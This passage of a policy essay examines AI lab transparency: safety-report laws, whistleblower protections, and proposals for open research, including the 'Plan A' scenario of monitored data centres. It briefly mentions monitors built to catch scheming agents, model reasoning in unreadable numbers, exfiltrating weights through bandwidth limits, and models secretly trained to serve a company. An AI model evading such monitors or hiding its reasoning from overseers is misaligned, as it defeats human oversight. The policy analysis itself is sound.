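The lawmakers had a good case that Google broke the spirit of its promise, but it's harder to show that Google violated the actual terms, because the commitments set no deadline and allowed companies to withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do disproportionate harm. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers.

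Other companies had similar room for interpretation. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider the model a frontier one, and Nolan reports that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. Voluntary promises still had some effect, since the lawmakers could at least hold Google to a commitment it had signed. But Google could decide for itself what the commitment meant, and it faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

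### What the law requires

California and the European Union have since turned some of these promises into legal duties, and New York is about to.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If SB 53 had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, this summary would probably have been due in March, because the law counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available for others to use.

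New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that make it similar to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so labs are still preparing for it as of December 2026.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The accompanying Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused but must still comply with the Act.

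| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model under the strictest rules | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public sees | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same as under SB 53 | Summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where needed to deal with serious risks |
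| What goes only to officials | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Full safety framework and model reports |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

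All three systems let companies withhold commercially sensitive material from the public. Under SB 53, a company can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The EU Code lets companies remove sensitive commercial information from their public summaries, but regulators get the full documents and have to keep them confidential.

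The trade-secret exemption could be very broad, because information qualifies partly through its owner's efforts to keep it secret. A lab that hides almost everything could therefore claim that almost everything is exempt. Having to explain redactions should discourage the most far-fetched claims, but California doesn't require an independent reviewer to check a lab's claims before publication.

A separate California law, AB 2013, is stricter. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and has no trade-secret exemption. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give up valuable secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

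The compute threshold may also exclude more models than legislators expected. According to McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 had training runs below it. SB 53 also counts later training, such as reinforcement learning. If he included all of that training, the law wouldn't have required public reports for most of these models, though Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. The EU's lower threshold would probably still cover these models.

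The biggest gap in public disclosure concerns models used only inside a company. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their public frameworks how they manage risks from internal use, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. But the summaries are exempt from public records requests, and a company doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it gives others access to it. In the EU, a model used only internally generally falls outside the AI Act if the work isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect people's rights. A lab could therefore use an extremely capable model for research for a long time before the public learned anything about it.

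Neither American law requires the kind of review that METR carried out. Legislators considered annual outside audits for SB 53 but dropped them before it passed. The EU Code generally requires signatories to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, though a company is exempt if it can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed.

Even fairly limited disclosure can help outsiders hold a lab to its commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could make the accusation only because it could compare two public documents.

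### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal risks that a company has hidden from evaluators, but they may lose their jobs or face a lawsuit. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He later said the company had accused him of leaking because he shared a document about safety with three outside researchers to get feedback. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised didn't lead to his departure. The next month, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the policy after the story came out.

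SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep the whistleblower informed of what they do about the report.

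These protections are narrow. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for risk may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers suspected lawbreaking, and much of what worries people inside the labs is legal. The RAISE Act has no comparable protections, but New York's general whistleblower law covers employees and individual contractors who report a substantial danger to public safety to a supervisor or public body.

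A 2016 federal law gives people immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This doesn't clearly cover someone reporting a dangerous but lawful experiment. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI workers, including contractors, who report dangers as well as violations.

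The EU's protections are broader. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger, or if officials fail to act on their report.

SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to the press, so Mills's sources couldn't rely on it for what they told her. It also doesn't protect METR's embedded staff, who can see much of what an Anthropic employee sees but don't work for Anthropic. If they found something alarming that Anthropic insisted on redacting, they would depend mainly on their contract and the narrower federal immunity.

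## Proposals for more open research

Audits and whistleblowers give the public a partial view of what labs hide. Other proposals would open more of the research itself. The general argument for this has four premises:

1. Research builds on shared results, so hidden findings hold other people back.
2. More reviewers find more errors, including dangerous ones.
3. Secrecy delays rivals only briefly, so a lab gives up little by publishing.
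4. The gains from openness exceed the added risk of misuse and racing.

Someone who accepts all four should want labs to publish nearly everything. But most of the proposals depend on only some of the four, so a person who worries a lot about misuse can still support several proposals.

| Proposal | What it would open | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Methods, some months late | Research builds on shared results; secrecy delays rivals only briefly |
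| Sharing safety methods | Safety research only | More reviewers find more errors |
| Structured access | Experiments on closed models | More reviewers find more errors |
| Public computing | None of the labs' own work | Research builds on shared results |
| Research commons | Joint work by universities, companies and others | Research builds on shared results; more reviewers find more errors |
| Fully open models | Everything about models built outside the frontier labs | The same two, and gains that exceed the risk |
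| Total research transparency | Nearly all frontier research, but not the weights | All four |

The fact that secrets leak quickly is a weaker argument for openness than it may seem. If rivals learn a method within months anyway, publishing it only gives it to them a few months sooner. Students and university researchers gain more from publication, because they hear less gossip and can't hire a lab's former staff.

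### Delayed publication

A lab could write up each method once it works and publish the write-up six months or a year later. Everyone would eventually see the method, but the lab would have to spend staff time on the write-up and would lose whatever remained of its lead.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a lab's rivals would work out a method in eight months and universities in three years. If the lab publishes after six months, its rivals get the method two months sooner and universities get it two and a half years sooner. Publishing after a delay would therefore reduce the gap between what labs know and what universities teach, and the lab would lose fairly little. It would do less for safety, since a warning about a dangerous model may be useless six months late.

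*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reviews how biology, computer security and nuclear research handle risky findings, and recommends that AI labs store theirs in private, time-stamped repositories. A board drawn from a lab's safety and security teams would review the catastrophic risks before the lab published anything. The main aim is to make labs more careful, but the time stamps would also let researchers who publish later prove that they were first, as American physicists did with the fission papers they held back until after the war.

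The main objection is that a delay can become permanent. Wasil and colleagues point out that a lab can always publish later but can never take a paper back, which favours waiting when the risks are unclear. The same argument applies at every later review, so a cautious board could keep a paper secret forever. A lab could avoid this by setting a release date at the start and requiring the board to give a specific reason for any extension.

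### Sharing only safety methods

Labs could publish their safety research promptly and keep everything else secret. Other labs could then use the methods, and outsiders could check them for mistakes. This would go further than existing exchanges between labs, which mostly cover threats and test results.

Most of these proposals would require staff time from the labs, but outside researchers also need funding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building "black box" monitors, which judge an AI agent by its visible behaviour, to catch agents that scheme. Researchers can build these monitors without access to a model's internals, so this project doesn't depend on labs becoming more open.

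Each lab can choose which of its methods to call safety research. Labs could instead agree in advance on a list of subjects to publish on. Ways to detect deception, failed safety methods and results from monitoring would be good candidates, because they reveal fairly little about how to build a better model. The list would leave out dual-use methods such as learning from human feedback, and some of those may matter more for safety than anything on it.

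### Structured access

Structured access lets outsiders run experiments on a model without holding its weights. A researcher sends a prompt or program to the lab's servers, which run it on the model and return only the results. A lab could let researchers read the model's full written reasoning, measure its internal activity, or fine-tune a copy that stays on the server.

Remote access to a lab's closed models would let researchers who have built a monitor for an open-weight model test whether it works on a stronger closed one. They could also repeat old experiments if the lab kept its retired models running. Unlike embedded evaluators, these researchers would work from their own universities, so a lab could admit many more of them. The lab would probably pay for the servers, unless a public body gave researchers grants to cover the cost.

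Strauss and colleagues want outsiders to have similar access to records of how people use AI products. Companies already collect these records to monitor quality, and standard software could pass some of them to researchers. But the records might help someone sue a company, so Strauss and colleagues think this access would probably require a safe harbour, a legal protection from liability.

A lab that controls access can turn away its critics. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically let the company approve what the academics publish. A regulator could choose the researchers instead. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for data from very large social media platforms and search engines. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which decides whether the company must provide the data. Extending this to AI models would be harder, because an experiment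 on a model's internal activity could reveal its architecture. The servers running the model could return only summaries of the measurements, which would protect the lab but make some research impossible.

### Public computing

Governments can also pay for computers that academics share. This would let more people do AI research and publish it, though it wouldn't reveal anything about the labs' research. The NSF, the main US funder of basic science outside medicine, announced $100 million in 2026 for regional hubs that will give researchers computing power, data and other AI resources.

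If the NSF spent the entire $100 million on chips at an assumed $2.50 an hour, it would get 40 million hours, about five times the chip time Meta reported for training Llama 4. This could still be far too little, because final training runs are only part of the cost of developing a model and the hubs will serve researchers in many fields.

Public computers could still help researchers find new methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's estimate that developers needed less than the equivalent of eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, for about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A university group could afford experiments of that size with some public help, but it would have more trouble testing whether an idea works at full scale.

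### A research commons

A research commons would combine computing power, people and models. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes Open Frontier, a one-day meeting of researchers and executives in San Francisco on 30 June 2026. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, convened it through his Laude Institute. He told the participants that decisions made by people like them were closing the frontier.

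The next day, Konwinski argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that labs were using safety to justify letting a few companies decide who may work at the frontier. He accepted that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But he thought Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5 showed how a company that controls access can come to believe it governs the technology.

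Konwinski wants universities, companies and public bodies to build a commons that would give researchers large-scale computing power, leading models and engineering support without requiring them to join a lab. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He acknowledges that its budget wouldn't match those of the biggest labs, where developing a model can cost billions of dollars. But he argues that having less money could push researchers towards new architectures and safety methods that the labs overlook. DeepSeek's work under chip shortages gives this argument some support, although DeepSeek still had far more computing power than any university.

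"Safety is error correction", Konwinski wrote, pointing to medicine, aviation and engineering. Aviation supports a narrower conclusion than his, since it is better evidence for sharing failures than for sharing methods. Aircraft makers keep many of their designs secret, and flying became safer partly because the law requires airlines to report serious incidents and lets independent investigators examine the wreckage.

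His other comparison is with the internet, whose designers published its protocols so that anyone could build on them. But a training method can be very expensive to discover and is worth less to its owner once competitors have it, while a protocol costs little to publish and becomes more useful to its inventors as more people adopt it. The US government also paid for much of the internet's early development, so the history supports Konwinski's call for public money more than any hope that companies will open up on their own.

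Nathan Lambert's *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, published in Interconnects, proposes that companies fund open models jointly. One reader replied that a consortium would work only if it could afford training runs on the labs' scale, and that disputes over governance and pooled intellectual property had ended every earlier attempt. Arrow's problem applies here too, since a company that stays out can use the open models for free. This is less of a problem for Nvidia, because companies that use the models without contributing still need chips.

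### Fully open national and philanthropic models

A government or charity can also pay a team to build a fully open model. Ai2's Olmo is the main American example. Swiss universities trained Apertus on a public supercomputer. Anyone can use a fully open model to test claims about training that they can't test with open weights alone.

In August 2025 the NSF and Nvidia committed $152 million to a project led by Ai2 to build fully open models for scientists. In Nvidia's announcement, Noah Smith, a research director at Ai2, called such models "part of the national research infrastructure" and said Ai2 couldn't build them without the company's computing power.

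These projects may struggle to keep up. Lambert now runs Trillium Labs, which Interconnects introduced in October 2026 as an organisation for the open science of frontier AI. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), he warned that the full post-training process was quickly becoming too expensive for most researchers, as pretraining had by early 2023. He thought a lot of money and commitment could solve this. He also saw large gaps in the published research on post-training, which an open project could fill without having the best model.

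Relying on Nvidia is another weakness. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November a major setback for American open models. Lambert wrote that Nvidia still had a financial reason to support these models, because it doesn't want to depend on a few big customers that might design their own chips. But the company could decide that other projects would reduce that dependence more effectively.

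Fully open models also carry the same misuse risk as other open-weight models, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. For now this is a fairly weak objection, because Olmo and Apertus are much less capable than open-weight models that anyone can already download. It would become stronger if the projects received enough money to catch up.

### Plan A and total research transparency

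The most radical proposal comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Unlike the group's earlier *AI 2027*, which was a forecast, it is a recommendation. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow AI development together, which delays superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

The plan depends on "total research transparency". Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Rodriguez and Cox that AI projects would no longer be "hoarding their secrets" for competitive reasons. Researchers everywhere would see nearly all frontier research, including algorithms, code, experiments and unfinished training runs, while model weights stayed secure.

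Companies would still own their data centres, but would do all their research in monitored ones. Auditors from both governments would check that the records were complete. Code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning would go into a database, and anyone could ask for material from it. Weights, some training data and some settings would go into another database that nobody, including the company's staff, could read. Outsiders could buy computing time in these centres and run the same kinds of experiments as employees, such as fine-tuning a half-trained model. Ordinary customers would use finished models in separate data centres.

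To guard against theft of the weights, the plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, which is plenty for code and papers. At one byte per parameter, copying out the 816 billion parameters of Meta's Muse Spark Open would take 816,000 seconds, or about nine and a half days. The limit would slow a theft but not prevent it. The plan would also copy all outgoing data to a public record, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as something else for more than a week.

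### How Plan A would produce and enforce rules

The proposal relies on outsiders noticing dangerous research early enough for governments to negotiate over it, rather than listing in advance what governments should ban.

In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills while people are using it. Companies and non-profits around the world notice, because the method could be very profitable. But it would undermine safety tests, since a model could gain dangerous abilities after passing them. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators disagree. The two presidents argue, threaten each other and finally agree that both countries will ban it, leaving the details to their regulators.

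Cotra thinks this openness would make rules much easier to write. Outside scientists wouldn't have to guess, as METR did, which facts would turn out to matter before asking for them, and they could discuss what they found with anyone from the start. They could also see directly whether companies were complying. Regulators would have less need to define every edge case, because many knowledgeable people could object when a company broke the spirit of a rule. Cotra expects researchers at rival companies to be especially useful, since they have the expertise and a motive to report violations.

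Governments want to know whether a company has secretly trained a model to serve the company's interests. Cotra argues that doing this secretly would be much harder if everyone could inspect the training.

Plan A suggests that transparency could also weaken the incentive to race. For example, a company could make its model more capable by letting it reason in numbers that people can't read. Today it might do this because it fears that a rival will do it first. Under Plan A, it would see that no rival was trying, and its rivals would quickly copy the method if it succeeded. But being first by even a few weeks might still be worth something. Companies would also have less reason to pay for safety research that competitors could use for free, so Plan A suggests subsidies or temporary patents on safety methods.

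Some theoretical work suggests that seeing a rival's work can help both sides stop dangerous research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a model of two companies whose research becomes more dangerous as it advances. If each can monitor the other precisely enough, both eventually stop. But each wants to stop second, because a company that stops first doesn't know whether its rival will follow. An agreement to stop on the same day would help, which is a reason to combine transparency with a treaty. Without a treaty, the earlier result by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that teams took greater risks when they knew more about each other's progress may be more relevant.

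### What Plan A would cost

Cotra concedes that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies into "essentially wiping out their ludicrously valuable IP", and that the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She therefore expects a more limited system based on outside audits, though she thinks it would make AI systems harder to trust.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts that the plan would dramatically cut AI companies' profits. Krier, who once worked for the UK government, had criticised the plan for weakening property rights and the incentive to develop useful products. The response argues that a slower pace would give companies and governments time to learn from their mistakes, and that more companies could reach the frontier if none could keep frontier algorithms to itself. Those companies would compete to build better products,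 but fewer investors might pay for the research behind them.

Krier also worried about state power, because the plan would let governments monitor data centres and shut down most of the computing power used for training. The authors replied that the US government can already order AI companies around, and that Plan A would let the public and other countries see what the government sees. This only partly answers the concern, because a government with a permanent connection to every data centre is more dangerous than one that can demand records when it has a reason to.

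Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, praises letting outsiders see how companies train AI but finds the plan incomplete. The plan has detailed arrangements for monitoring computers and for letting each country destroy the other's computers, but no procedure for settling a dispute before it reaches that point. In the continual-learning example, the presidents bargain until one gives in. One of Plan A's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that even unstructured bargaining over shared facts would improve on the present situation.

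The critique also doubts that Chinese leaders would sign such an intrusive deal to avoid falling behind, and puts the American lead at about eight months. The author answered that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. This may be true, but both countries would have to want the deal at the same time.

Plan A would reduce openness in one respect, by banning new advanced open-weight models. People could read how a company trained its model but couldn't run the model on their own computers. The author said the plan would still work reasonably well without this ban.

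The authors also considered two more secretive versions. The table gives their rough guesses about each, and they admit that they aren't security experts.

| Version | What outsiders learn | Algorithmic progress that leaks to secret projects | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | 67% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports from auditors | 47% | 40% |
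| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, and researchers can't leave the site | 14% | 0% |

The estimate for total transparency is below 100% because some progress comes from better training data, which would stay secret. On these figures, the public would learn more than twice as much under total transparency as under filtered transparency, while leaks would rise by less than half. The authors prefer total transparency because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

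### Detecting secret projects

Publishing every algorithm would help anyone secretly breaking the agreement, so Plan A would need a good way to find violators. Scher, who works at MIRI, examined this problem for a stricter agreement that would ban frontier research. Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check compliance, from whistleblowers and search warrants to software that reads companies' code.

Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. Chips and buildings are the only parts of AI research that are easy to see, and small experiments need few of them. Barnett's estimate is encouraging for universities, but it also suggests that inspectors would struggle to detect small experiments, because Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of eight H100s in the world.

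Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find hidden projects. Scher suggests offering rewards, as does the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

This works better when a project needs many people. If, to use invented figures again, each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, independently of the others, the chance that somebody reports a project with 200 staff is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With ten staff it is about 10%. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, and Scher warns that eventually it may need only computing power.

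Scher proposes that inspectors, or their software, review training code on all large, known computing clusters for unfamiliar methods. A group that had secretly developed a better algorithm could then use it only on its own hidden chips, even if inspectors never found the project. Declared companies could also have permanent inspectors, as every American nuclear power plant has had since 1978.

Scher's approach conflicts with Plan A over whether to keep algorithms secret. Scher counts secrecy among the ways to slow hidden projects, and also suggests that authorities review some research before publication. Plan A would give up that protection in return for more public scrutiny, relying instead on holding back the development of new algorithms and controlling the supply of chips. Both approaches would give governments powers they could abuse, and Scher acknowledges that a badly run system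 could suppress legitimate research or political opposition.

### Money, staff and law by December 2026

The proposals with the most support are the ones that don't require frontier labs to give anything up.

| Proposal | Money | Organisation | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | The labs' own | Individual labs | None |
| Sharing safety methods | More than $5 million in one round of grants | Frontier Model Forum | No general duty to publish |
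| Structured access | Mostly the labs' own | Individual labs | EU regulators can demand access, but academics can't |
| Public computing | $100 million for US hubs | NSF | California has planned a public cluster |
| Research commons | $100 million from Konwinski | Laude Institute | None |
| Fully open models | $152 million for the Ai2 project | Ai2, Swiss universities, Trillium Labs | None needed |
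| Total research transparency | No public funding | AI Futures Project | None, and it would need a treaty |

Legal support for these proposals is limited. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, but other researchers have no right to demand access. California's SB 53 created a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but left the funding to later budgets.

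Semafor reported that Konwinski put $100 million of his own money into the Laude Institute. The institute's Moonshots programme gave eight teams $250,000 each to develop projects and compete for a $10 million round of funding. Bak-Coleman (2026, *Oh Laude-y!*) puts the programme's total at about $44 million, including $17.25 million from the NSF, and criticises how it chose the winners. The selection committee included Alphabet's chair and a senior Google AI scientist. Bak-Coleman considered 13 of the academics on the committee likely applicants, and eight of them were on teams that won money. This doesn't show that the projects were weak or that anyone judged their own application, but the selection process is awkward for a commons meant to give researchers independence from big technology companies.

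Other funders support open AI more broadly. Current AI, a non-profit founded at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, has $400 million in commitments to build a "public option for AI", according to Willison (2026) in *Open Source AI Gap Map*. Its map of the field covers 421 products in detail, including 85 models and 50 datasets. The Sentient Foundation has a $42 million programme of grants and investments for people building AGI in the open, as Turner (2026) reported in *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders*. Neither sum would cover much of the cost of training a frontier model.

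No government backs Plan A, though many people at the labs support some of the work it would require. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research (quoted in Willison). That request doesn't commit the companies to sharing their research with anyone.
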